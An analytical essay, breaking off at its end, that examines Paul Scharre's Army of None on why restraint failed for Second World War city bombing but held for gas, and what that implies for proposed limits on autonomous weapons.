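# Paul Scharre's Army of None on the failure of restraint in Second World War city bombing and its lessons for autonomous weapons

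## The bombing of cities in Scharre's history of weapons bans

*Army of None* (2018) is a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre about weapons that find and attack targets on their own and whether states could agree to limit them. Scharre looks for an answer in the history of attempts to ban other weapons. The failed attempt that matters most to his argument is the effort to avoid bombing cities in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both meant at first to keep their bombers away from each other's cities, but both had given that up by the autumn of 1940. Yet neither used poison gas on the other's forces or cities at any point in the war. Scharre concludes that a limit on a weapon needs a clear line that armies cannot cross gradually.

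Scharre is a former US Army Ranger. Later, as a civilian at the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. Since 2014 he has worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once launched, searches for, selects and attacks targets on its own. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys any it finds without human approval. A supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets itself, but a person watches and can stop it. More than thirty countries had defensive systems of this kind when Scharre wrote, mainly to protect ships and bases from rockets and missiles. An antipersonnel autonomous weapon targets people rather than objects such as ships, tanks or radars. A complete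 ban forbids a weapon in all circumstances, while a use restriction allows the weapon but forbids some uses of it. The rules on bombing cities were use restrictions, so air forces could still own bombers and send them against troops, ships and factories.

### The table of bans

Chapter 20, "The Pope and the Crossbow", is about why some bans hold and others do not. Scharre thinks the outcome depends mostly on how horrible states perceive a weapon to be, on its military utility (how much they think it helps to win) and on how many countries have to cooperate. "Horribleness", his own word, covers weapons that seem cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. He gives little weight to whether a treaty is legally binding. In his view, reciprocity, the expectation that the enemy will answer in kind, deters governments from breaking a ban. For two enemies to hold back together, they also need a focal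 point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a limit so simple and conspicuous that adversaries can settle on it without negotiating.

He backs this up with a table of more than forty attempts at control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. For each one he records the type of rule, its legal status, whether it worked and what motivated it. These seven rows give an idea of the spread:

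| Weapon | Rule | Type of rule | Legally binding? | Successful? | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow | Church councils, 1097 and 1139 | Banned use | Yes | Failed | Political control |
| Firearms in Japan | Tokugawa shogunate, 1607–1867 | Effectively prohibited production | Yes | Successful for about 250 years | Political control |
| Expanding bullets | Hague Declaration, 1899 | Banned use | Yes | Successful in limiting battlefield use | Unnecessary suffering |
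| Bombing of undefended cities | Hague Declaration, 1907 | Banned use | Yes | Failed | Civilian casualties |
| Submarines | Hague 1907, London 1930 and 1936 | Regulated use | Yes | Failed, compliance collapsed in war | Civilian casualties |
| Chemical and bacteriological weapons | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Banned use | Yes | Largely successful on the battlefield in the Second World War | Unnecessary suffering |
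| Blinding lasers | Protocol IV to the CCW, 1995 | Banned use | Yes | Successful | Unnecessary suffering |

(The CCW is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus.)

All seven rules were legally binding, so legal force does not explain which succeeded and which failed. Elsewhere in the table, Scharre lists an unwritten rule as a success, the understanding among First World War soldiers that nobody should carry a sawback bayonet. The motives are more informative, since four of the six outright failures in the full table aimed to protect civilians: the 1907 rule on cities, two separate efforts to restrain submarines, and the CCW's 1980 rules on land mines. In the column for the type of rule, Scharre files both the Geneva Protocol and the 1907 rule under "banned use", although the first forbade any use of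 gas in war and the second only protected one kind of target. His argument later depends on this difference.

Scharre marks restraint in the bombing of cities as "failed", although his first three factors seem to favor it. He calls such bombing largely ineffective and universally reviled, and in 1940 restraint required only two parties.

### From the Hague to the Blitz

The book gives the story a single paragraph. Four years later, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gave a fuller account while reviewing the historical cases again at length.

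Army of None begins its account at the Hague in 1899, where states agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. In 1907 they renewed that ban and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns, villages and buildings "by whatever means". Neither restrained anyone for long. About a month into the First World War, a German zeppelin bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. The raids on Britain killed some 1,400 people, far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died, but the fear they spread in London helped persuade the Royal Air Force (RAF) that heavier bombing could break a population's will.

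In 1923 negotiators drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which no state formally adopted. The rules prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and barred crews from attacking military targets they could not hit without bombing the population indiscriminately. They were looser near the front line, where crews could bomb a town if the concentration of troops was important enough to justify the danger to its people. Scharre and Lamberth see these convoluted rules as a sign of the trouble to come, because targets such as refineries, railway stations and ports stand in and around cities. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously resolved that air forces should not intentionally bomb civilians, should attack only identifiable military targets, and should not negligently harm people living nearby.

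On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was meanwhile bombing Poland heavily, including Warsaw. It argued that the 1907 rule covered only undefended cities and that Warsaw was defended. Scharre and Lamberth suspect it mattered more that Poland could hardly hit back. The Poles managed one air attack on Germany, against a factory at Ohlau.

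Hitler was careful towards Britain, which could hit back. He forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless the British attacked first. The British did bomb German ships, but they left targets on land alone. Then, on 14 May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about a thousand Dutch civilians, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the attack "changed the British calculus", and Britain began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in more than a dozen German cities, with such poor aim that the bombing was in practice indiscriminate. Germany replied on a small scale. In Directive 17, issued at the beginning of August, Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe (the German air force) to attack the RAF's flying units, their ground installations and the aircraft industry, and reserved for himself any decision on terror attacks as reprisals.

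In both versions of the account, a navigation error ended this restraint. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London. The British retaliated against Berlin. Enraged, Hitler promised in a public speech to eradicate British cities if the British attacked German ones on a large scale, and the Luftwaffe began the Blitz, the nine-month bombing campaign against London and other British cities. Scharre and Lamberth write that "accident, miscalculation, and emotion caused the conflict to escalate".

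The RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four* gives the same familiar sequence of mistake, retaliation and revenge. But the longer version raises a problem that is missing from the short one in the book. If British bombers were already hitting German cities indiscriminately in May and June, restraint had broken down, in effect if not in intention, well before German bombers got lost over London.

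### Overy's chronology

The British historian Richard Overy, who has written several books on the air war, emphasizes those earlier months. In a short article for Oxford University Press's OUPblog, he calls it a persistent myth that Germany started the bombing war. From the night of 11/12 May 1940, when the RAF raided Mönchengladbach in western Germany, British bombers attacked targets in or near German towns every night that conditions allowed.

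The bombing of Rotterdam therefore cannot explain the first British raid on a German town, which came about three days earlier. Thirty-seven aircraft set out to attack industrial and transport targets, and four people died. The bigger step came on 15 May, when the War Cabinet approved attacks on the Ruhr and nearly a hundred bombers left the same night. Overy's *The Battle of Britain* (2001) places the formal permission after Rotterdam, but the cabinet papers suggest that Rotterdam played a smaller part in the decision. Yufan Wang, who studied the papers for a master's thesis, *Understanding Optimism* (2026), found that ministers had provisionally agreed on 13 May, the day before Rotterdam, to bomb oil refineries and marshalling yards in the Ruhr even if civilians were killed. They then postponed the operation for three or four days.

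Wang nonetheless calls Rotterdam the last straw that brought the ministers together, though the thesis reports mostly other reasons. Ministers wanted to help the armies in France, to show the French that Britain would fight on, and to use Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, before operations wore it down. They also hoped to make Germany retaliate early, before the Luftwaffe had settled into bases in the Low Countries. That last reason fits poorly with Scharre's use of reciprocity, in which fear of retaliation restrains governments, because here a government counted retaliation as a benefit. A chapter on German doctrine in *Airpower in 20th Century* also names the worsening military situation, not Rotterdam, as the trigger. At most, Rotterdam seems to have brought forward by a day or two what the cabinet already meant to do.

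Overy also disagrees with the standard account of the September raids. He sees the raids on London as the last stage of softening up southern England before a landing planned for 15 September. German commanders believed that the RAF's fighter force was almost finished, and they moved on to the next phase of a campaign they had planned in July. Heavy night attacks on Bristol, Liverpool and Birmingham came before the raids on London. On 2 September Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, ordered the systematic destruction of selected targets in London. The label "vengeance" was partly meant for the German public. People in western Germany were demanding reprisals after weeks of nights in shelters, and since the raids on London were coming anyway, it was easy, according to Overy's article, to present the first big one as revenge.

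This does not fully rule out the bombing of Berlin as a cause. The British first bombed Berlin on the night of 25/26 August, and Göring's order came a week later, so the dates are consistent with revenge. Horst Boog, a German historian of the Luftwaffe, accepts this possibility in his contribution to the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought*. He warns that documents on the decision are scarce, and he finds several causes. The Luftwaffe had an older plan to draw British fighters into battle over London. Its intelligence staff thought the RAF had only 150 to 300 fighters left, whereas Overy puts the true figure at 738 operational aircraft on 6 September. Hitler's anger over Berlin, Boog writes, "also played a part". Hitler had again forbidden attacks on London on 24 August, but on 31 August the Luftwaffe's operations staff told two air fleets to prepare a "reprisal" attack on the city.

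Boog also reads the British side differently from Scharre. He agrees that the bombing of 24 August was inadvertent, but thinks Churchill saw it as a chance to take pressure off the RAF's fighter stations. Churchill expected Hitler to feel bound to answer a raid on Berlin with raids on London. If Boog is right, the Berlin raid was calculated as well as retaliatory.

There are even doubts that the bombing was an accident. The Battle of Britain Historical Society, quoted by HistoryNet, points out that bombs hit some areas between 11 pm and 1.30 am and others after 3 am, so there must have been more than one raid. This is weak evidence for a deliberate attack, because several crews can lose their way in one night. Hitler's renewed prohibition on the same date also counts against any order to bomb the capital.

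If the stray bombs changed little, Scharre loses the neatest part of his story, the final step that nobody chose. He and Lamberth write that neither side suddenly decided escalation was in its interest and that each simply believed it was retaliating. That description does not fit the British cabinet well, because it discussed bombing the Ruhr for several days before doing it.

The rest of Scharre's account, that the limit gave way because it was a matter of degree, has stronger support. Britain loosened its orders in steps. In August 1939 British instructions treated it as illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target. On 4 June 1940 the Air Ministry permitted attacks on factories, shipyards and power supplies where some civilian deaths were unavoidable. In July it let crews choose another target if they could not find the first, and on 30 October it directed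 Bomber Command to cause heavy destruction in large towns. Until that last order the targets were officially military, and the War Cabinet minutes approving the Ruhr raids had the word "military" underlined. Overy writes that German leaders could find no pattern in the scattered and inaccurate British attacks and assumed that the aim was to terrorise the population, while the British were just as puzzled by the German raids of June and July. Each side had a limit in its orders that the other could not see in the bombing. This is better evidence for Scharre's view than a few lost aircrews, but he does not use it.

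The German limit did not disappear in September either. On 14 September, a week into the Blitz, Hitler rejected a proposal from the Luftwaffe's chief of staff to bomb residential districts and cause mass panic. Boog dates the decision to begin intentionally indiscriminate raids to the spring of 1942. The distinction meant little to Londoners, since the Blitz killed 43,000 people, 28,000 of them in the capital, many in the crowded working-class streets around the docks.

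The revised chronology also allows for the rival explanation that the British dropped the limit because they thought bombing would help them win. Scharre and Lamberth object that there is no evidence that political leaders in either country expected a quick surrender. Even if they are right, ministers could have thought the raids worth making without expecting one. Wang reports that in the discussions of May 1940 Churchill thought attacks on oil plants might "cut Germany at its tap root". With France collapsing, he had few other ways to strike at Germany. A sharper line between military and civilian targets might not have stopped a government in that position.

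## Why Scharre thinks restraint held for gas and failed for bombing

Scharre blames the failure of 1940 on the kind of limit Britain and Germany were trying to keep, after ruling out other explanations. He starts with his three factors, under which states will probably keep to a ban on a weapon they find horrific and only marginally useful, but break a ban on one that wins battles, however terrible it is. States that own nuclear weapons have kept them because they are decisive, even though they are worse than gas for civilians, soldiers and the environment. Gas is not decisive. If Saddam Hussein had used it on American troops, more of them might have died, but Scharre thinks neither the 1991 nor the 2003 war would have gone differently.

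Gas is still useful in war because it disrupts operations and frightens troops. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of it forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. If usefulness were the only factor, armies would use gas far more than they do. The number of states involved also matters, because one defector can make an agreement collapse. In Scharre's view, this made arms control easier in the Cold War, when there were two great powers, than in the early twentieth century, when all the powers had to agree.

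The three factors don't explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas but bombed each other's cities, because in Scharre's reading they favored restraint in both cases.

Scharre can explain more of the difference through reciprocity. Japan used gas in small amounts against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but neither used it on an enemy that could retaliate in kind. Bombing began the same way, when Hitler bombed Warsaw but spared British cities. But reciprocity restrains governments only while they agree about who has broken the rule. Once Britain and Germany each blamed the other for breaking it, they bombed cities in retaliation, though the threat of retaliation had earlier held them back.

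### "No gas" and "some gas"

Scharre uses Schelling's idea of focal points to explain why restraint held for gas but not for bombing. Two armies dividing up territory, for example, may both stop at a river without communicating. Schelling thought the strongest limits were those "that are qualitative and not a matter of degree", and "no gas" is such a limit. "Some gas" could mean gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, only from vehicles or shells, or only after a warning. Schelling allowed that some of these limits might make sense, but enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess which limit the other side has in mind. If they guess differently the first time, they may lose the chance of any limit.

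In effect, the rule on cities allowed "some bombing". Bombers attacked ships first, then military targets on land, where they inevitably killed civilians, and then cities, and no single step was very large. It was unclear how near to a city a target could be before an attack on it counted as an attack on the city. Scharre and Lamberth say that orders relying on this distinction proved impractical because bombs were so inaccurate, and they credit the point to Schelling. He made it in the 1960s while criticising the "no cities" doctrine of the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, who wanted to aim nuclear weapons at the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its population. Attacking the enemy's whole nuclear arsenal would still have killed tens of millions of people.

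The "no gas" limit was closer to "no gas unless they start", because Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that the Geneva Protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Britain also planned to use gas if Germany invaded, targeting German-held ports where the dockworkers had no protection. Germany never landed, so the limit was never tested in this way.

A bigger problem with the 2022 paper is that the rule on gas became simpler between the wars while gas itself became less promising, so comparing the two wars cannot separate the effects of these changes. Scharre and Lamberth call the 1925 protocol a helpful focal point "but not the decisive factor" in why armies used gas in the First World War and not in the Second. They think the key difference was what armies knew. In 1915 gas was an unknown quantity that might break the stalemate, and by 1939 everyone knew it would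 not change the outcome. That explanation is about military utility, but clarity could also have played a part. The 1899 rule banned only gas-filled projectiles, and at Ypres in April 1915 the Germans released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters opened by hand.

### Submarines as a third case

Submarines are a useful check because the rules for them failed even faster. Under the old law of naval war, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship and in some circumstances sink it, but only after giving a warning and providing for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only advantage, and it had no room to take the crew aboard.

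Britain made compliance harder still. It began arming merchant ships in 1913 and assured the United States that they would fire only if fired upon, but it instructed them to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. By the Second World War, even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to the Royal Navy. Hitler ordered his fleet to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war, but within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed unlit near the British Isles or used their radios when stopped.

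By then a German captain had already broken the rules. On the evening of 3 September 1939, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia off Ireland, against explicit orders, and 112 people died. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, examines the sinking in detail. Together with the case studies in the 2022 paper, his account makes it possible to compare the three weapons on each of the conditions that matter to Scharre:

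| Condition | Gas | Bombing of cities | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the limit | No use at all | Military targets allowed, civilians off limits | Attack allowed after a warning, with the crew safe |
| Gradual steps | None: first use is an open break | Ships, then military targets on land, then cities | Warships, then ships that fight back or use their radios, then all shipping |
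| Risk of accident | Real, since gas travelled with armies | High, especially at night | High, since a captain can mistake a liner for a warship |
| Leaders' control | Good while stocks stay in depots | Poor once crews are in the air | Poor once captains are at sea |
| Visibility of a breach | Good in principle | Poor: a missed factory looks like a raid on a town | Mixed: the sinking is plain, the reason for it is not |
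| Fear of reprisal | Strong on both sides | Strong at first, then a motive for attack | Uneven, since Britain depended more on sea trade |

The book gives little attention to governments' control over the use of their weapons, and the later paper gives it more. A government could lock its gas away and decide for itself whether anyone used it. It could not do the same with bombers, because it wanted them over enemy territory every night, attacking targets that the rules allowed, with junior officers making the decisions.

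Submarine warfare is harder for Scharre to explain. The submarine rules were very clear in that they were precise and written down. The major powers, including Britain and Germany, had reaffirmed them as recently as 1936, while no interwar treaty on bombing came into force. Yet restraint failed in submarine warfare before it failed in bombing. Schelling uses "clarity" to mean simplicity, however, and a rule that depends on how a merchant captain uses his guns and radio is not simple. Even so, a submarine captain could understand that he had to warn ships and rescue their crews, and still refuse because surfacing might get him killed.

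Scharre and Lamberth account for this in 2022 by sorting the factors under two headings. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness. Feasibility covers how clear the limit is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check on each other, and how many states are needed for it to work. The ability to comply is a new factor. They argue that states did at first restrain their submarines and bombers, but gave up when the practical difficulties became obvious. This seems to me an improvement on chapter 20, although it gives clarity a smaller role in the explanation.

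### Complete bans and use restrictions

From these cases and the others in his table, Scharre concludes that complete bans last longer than restrictions on use. States have mostly kept to the bans on expanding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, environmental modification and blinding lasers. They have complied poorly with rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on submarines, incendiary weapons and, in the CCW's 1980 protocol, land mines. He finds that rules meant to protect civilians succeeded only when a treaty forbade even possessing the weapon. "No submarines" or "no aircraft" would have been clearer, he writes, though it is hard to imagine a great power accepting either in 1939.

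The treaties on antipersonnel land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) allow exceptions through their definitions, even though their members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons. An antivehicle mine does not count as an antipersonnel mine, even if it has an anti-handling device that can kill a person. Negotiators defined cluster munitions partly by the number and weight of the smaller munitions they release, so that some countries could keep weapons they already had. Australia, for example, could keep an artillery shell that releases two antitank munitions.

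Scharre thinks the arrangement works because people find it easier to stigmatise a weapon that seems wrong everywhere. He is warier of exceptions when a technology is still changing, and the canisters at Ypres showed why. For new weapons he prefers rules about purpose, such as the protocol on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on power.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because states are most willing to completely ban weapons they can do without. Armies can still lawfully use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they lose little by giving up lasers that blind permanently. A better test would be a complete ban on a weapon that great powers valued as much as their bombers. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles may come closest, but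 only two countries had to agree and they were at peace.

Scharre also wants transparency, which he distinguishes from inspections. States need to know whether others are complying, but they can often find out without a verification regime. The Geneva Protocol had none, and warships and missile defense sites are hard to hide. Inspections help when a country might be building a weapon in secret. This part of his argument rests mainly on other treaties, many of them from the Cold War. The bombing case adds little, except that each side in 1940 had trouble telling what the other's crews were aiming at.

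### Legro's explanation from military culture

Legro compares the same three weapons and asks why some incidents led to escalation while governments dismissed others. He attributes the difference to military culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about the best way to fight. If a forbidden weapon suits those beliefs, commanders treat an enemy's mistake as deliberate and push for retaliation. If it does not, they accept that accidents happen, keep the news quiet and carry on as before.

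The German submarine service had trained its crews to attack trade aggressively. U-30 sank the Athenia on a clear evening, after coming close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible. Only Karl Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it likely. The Royal Navy, by contrast, relied on battleships and regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The Salmon could lawfully have sunk the Bremen, which was serving as a troopship.

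For bombing, the roles were reversed. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF after the First World War, taught that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the material damage by twenty to one. He kept officers who agreed with him, and the RAF's new colleges spread the doctrine. On 25 May 1940 the British Chiefs of Staff concluded that economic pressure, bombing and revolts in occupied countries might defeat Germany. Churchill had doubted for years that terrorising civilians could win a war, but by 8 July he saw no way through without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". Later that month, weeks before the stray bombs fell on London, he asked about bombing Berlin and gave 1 September as a planning date.

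The Luftwaffe mainly supported the army, and even its heavy bombers had to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. When British bombs fell on the Ruhr in May 1940, Germany did not retaliate in kind, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked. When twelve German aircraft strayed over London in August and killed four people, by Legro's count, Churchill called for retaliation the next day. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the Luftwaffe was busy in France in May and Hitler hoped for peace with Britain. But German restraint continued after the fall of France and through weeks of British raids.

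His evidence on gas is the most striking, because soldiers on both sides did come into contact with it:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jaslo, killing several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the army decided that it lacked objective evidence.
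- In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid and the gas killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies censored the medical reports.
- At Anzio a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

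Neither the British nor the German military much wanted to use gas. British officers remembered it as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield, and the RAF did not want to give up space in its bombers for it. German planners wanted fast offensives, which gas would have slowed.

These incidents complicate Scharre's picture of a clear threshold that nobody can cross unnoticed. Armies crossed it, or seemed to, and their enemies chose to ignore it. Scharre could reply that those enemies feared a gas war, and there is some support for this. In 1942 the British Army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because it thought India was vulnerable. But Legro notes that the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

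Legro compares his cultural theory with three rivals on seven outcomes. His theory matches all seven. The theory that military organisations generally push for escalation matches three, and the theories based on the friction of war and the fear of a surprise attack match two each. However, Legro already knew the outcomes when he scored his own theory, and he did not include Schelling's focal points among the rivals. His theory also fits accidents better than deliberate decisions. Legro himself says that the US Navy neglected the submarine between the wars, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

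### The RAF's faith in bombing

Scharre thinks usefulness cannot explain the failure of restraint because he considers the bombing of cities largely ineffective. But the factor in his own framework is military utility as states perceive it, and the RAF, which had built its plans on bombing, believed in 1940 that it was highly useful. The framework would therefore predict failure whether or not the limit was clear. Legro's explanation avoids this problem because the RAF's mistaken belief is central to it.

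Scharre could answer that the RAF's beliefs were not the government's, and that political leaders did not expect a quick surrender. But Churchill's words in July show that he thought bombing necessary, however long it took. A better reply would accept that the RAF's faith in bombing gave Britain a motive, and add that the vague limit made that motive easy to act on. The government could move from ships to refineries to towns without deciding to abandon the rule. Gas offered no such gradual route, but neither army was eager to use gas, so the effect of lacking one went largely untested.

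The Blitz supports Scharre's argument better. The Luftwaffe had little faith that bombing could break civilian morale, so its culture should have kept it from attacking London, and for months it did. That culture can't explain why German bombers attacked the city in September. Scharre believes they were retaliating, while Overy attributes the attacks to preparations for invasion.

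## How Scharre tests four proposals for autonomous weapons

In chapter 21, "Are Autonomous Weapons Inevitable?", Scharre turns his history into a test. He thinks any attempt to restrain autonomous weapons has to meet three conditions:

- States need a clear focal point, and the simpler the line the better.
- The weapon's horribleness has to outweigh its military utility, so that states feel little temptation to break the rule.
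- There has to be enough transparency for states to trust that nobody is secretly building what they have given up.

These conditions differ slightly from the three factors in chapter 20. Scharre listed horribleness and military utility separately there, but here he combines them into one condition. He also turns focal points and transparency, which he used in that chapter to explain how restraint works, into requirements. He omits the number of states that have to cooperate, which is odd because software spreads easily and the CCW can adopt nothing without consensus. Scharre and Lamberth restored this factor in 2022, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) keeps it.

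Reciprocity is the reason for two of the conditions, though it is not one itself. Fear of retaliation restrains governments only if they agree on what counts as a breach and can see one when it happens.

Lack of clarity alone rules out many possible rules. Scharre calls a rule such as "no general intelligence" dead on arrival. In 2015 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and he finds every word of that phrase ambiguous. If states could agree on which weapons were offensive, he writes, they would have banned them long ago. He considers "meaningful human control" even vaguer, though many states and campaigners use the phrase to describe the human role they want the law to require.

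### HARM and Harpy

Two weapons that attack enemy radars show how hard it is to draw a line. The American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which homes in on radars, has a range of a little over 90 kilometers and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It cannot wait for a radar to appear, so the pilot has to know of a particular radar and fire at it. The Harpy can circle for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometers, so whoever launches it only has to think that there are radars somewhere in the area.

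Scharre classes the HARM as semiautonomous, because a person chooses its target, and the Harpy as autonomous. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared homing missiles like the HARM to a police dog sent after a suspect, as opposed to a stray dog that roams the streets and attacks whomever it likes.

Neither the HARM nor the Harpy is especially intelligent. Scharre thinks the difference is how much freedom each one has, which is a matter of degree. The user's intentions matter too. If a crew knows where a radar is and sends a Harpy to that spot, a person has in effect chosen the target, just as with the HARM. A later version of the Harpy, the Harop, has a radio link that lets an operator pick the target directly. An enemy looking at a wrecked radar could not tell how the target had been chosen.

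The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which can fly up to 500 nautical miles, raises the same problem. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, called it "autonomous" until a 2014 *New York Times* article about it, then "semi-autonomous", and finally dropped both terms. The company says that the missile destroys a "predefined" target. The LRASM is semiautonomous if that means one particular ship, but autonomous if it means any enemy warship. Scharre concludes that it is semiautonomous from a company video, though a rival navy might want better proof. In the video, people launch missiles at a specific cruiser and destroyer, and one missile sorts through five objects to find its ship.

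Whether a loitering weapon complies with a rule on autonomy depends on its software and on what the person who launched it knew. The rule on bombing cities had a similar weakness, because compliance depended on what a crew was aiming at.

### A ban on fully autonomous weapons

Scharre's first option is to ban fully autonomous weapons, his term for those that nobody supervises. He looks for distinctions that states could observe. Today's defensive systems are either immobile or attached to a vehicle with people on board, so a distinction between fixed and mobile weapons could work where one between offensive and defensive weapons would not. Among mobile weapons, he would separate vehicles that return if they find no target from munitions that fly one way. The ban would then cover robotic vehicles that hunt for targets on their own. It would allow ship defenses, which their crews can watch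 and physically disable, and the Harpy, his main example of an autonomous weapon.

Scharre would allow one-way munitions because he expects armed forces not to waste them. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had an autonomous missile, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, told Scharre that he would want to know something was there before firing, "because the weapons cost money" and he might have to fight again the next day. A commander would not have that worry with a drone that can return to base.

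But a cheap munition also removes it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre emphasizes how cheap and disposable drones can be. He also conceded in the 2018 talk that the line between missiles and drones is blurring, which causes trouble for treaties. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1980s arrangement to limit the spread of missiles, classes drones as missiles because drones then were mostly simple one-way targets. A treaty that depended on whether a weapon was recoverable could become outdated in the same way.

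Scharre expects the ban to fail even if its lines are workable. When he wrote, six countries were developing experimental stealth drones for use in places where an enemy might jam their communications. Their governments could promise that a person would authorize every attack, but nobody could check. Autonomy would be useful for finding ships and mobile missile launchers, and it is hard to argue that destroying a radar shocks the conscience. A drone with a person in the loop would need only a software patch to attack without one, and Scharre thinks that in a war states would "flip the switch, and quickly". Similarly, the British needed only new orders, not new bombers, to attack towns instead of refineries in 1940.

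However, chapter 19 suggests that the temptation may be weaker. Scharre writes there that it is hard to argue that fully autonomous weapons are necessary outside immediate self-defense, and that the main reason to build them seems to be the fear that others will. He also shows that a person can stay involved with very little radio contact. A grainy image of a convoy from an F-15 strike in Iraq takes up 12 kilobytes. CODE, a Pentagon research program, aimed to work over a link of 50 kilobits per second, which could carry one such image every two seconds. An operator could view the image and approve or refuse the attack within a few seconds. If a link like that survived jamming, states would have much less reason to switch their weapons to full autonomy. Scharre does not weigh this against his forecast in chapter 21, and in Foreign Affairs (2024) he still doubted that a wholesale ban was realistic,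 while arguing for narrower rules.

### A ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons

Scharre is more hopeful about banning autonomous weapons that target people. The line is clearer because such a ban would need few exemptions. The homing missiles and automated defenses in wide use target objects. He borrows a slogan from the navy engineer John Canning, "let machines target machines; let people target people".

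Such weapons also seem more horrible. If a machine attacks a tank by mistake, the crew can climb out, but "a person can't stop being human". The weapons could also be misused to massacre civilians. Scharre thinks public revulsion could be decisive in winning political support for a ban.

In the 2018 talk, Scharre added that the laws of war are much harder to apply to people than to objects. In Afghanistan he saw armed men who were only protecting their property from bandits, and soldiers could not lawfully shoot them. Soldiers also may not shoot an enemy who surrenders. If a machine recognized surrender by raised arms and a white cloth, enemy troops could raise their arms and keep advancing. He said there was a case for putting such machines off limits for this reason, but he did not commit to that position.

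Armies would give up little by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They take people out of decisions to gain speed or to keep fighting when communications fail, and neither reason applies well here. Mass infantry charges have not worked since the invention of the machine gun, so a sentry gun like South Korea's would be almost as effective if a person took an extra half second to approve a shot. Early in a war, when communications are most in doubt, armies will be attacking radars, aircraft and ships. They may want small weapons to kill a particular terrorist leader, but a person would choose that target.

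Transparency is still weak. Other countries have to trust a government that says a person controls its sentry guns, and any armed ground robot could have a software patch ready to make it autonomous. Terrorists could build their own weapons. Only large-scale production would be hard to hide. But a government needs less proof of other countries' restraint if it would hold back anyway, and Scharre argues that if the weapons are not very useful, a little cheating need not force anyone else to follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he similarly says that the United States would not want biological weapons even if other countries had secret programs, because the risk of blowback is too high.

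The line between targeting machines and targeting people is less clear than in Canning's slogan, since a machine that attacks trucks also kills the drivers. The land mine treaty leaves a similar gap by exempting antivehicle mines.

Scharre also claims that concern about harm to civilians has never made a preemptive ban succeed, which would count against this proposal. A possible exception is the 1976 convention against using the environment as a weapon. His own table lists it as a success motivated by both civilian casualties and preventing an arms race, and chapter 20 treats it as a preemptive ban. The second motive weakens it as a counterexample, but a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons would also have mixed motives.

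### Rules of the road

A ban on machines that target people would not help when two countries' robots meet at sea. In his talk, Scharre described how China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned it after a protest and said that a junior person had acted without authorization. Scharre asked what an armed robotic ship should do if someone tried to board it while its communications were jammed.

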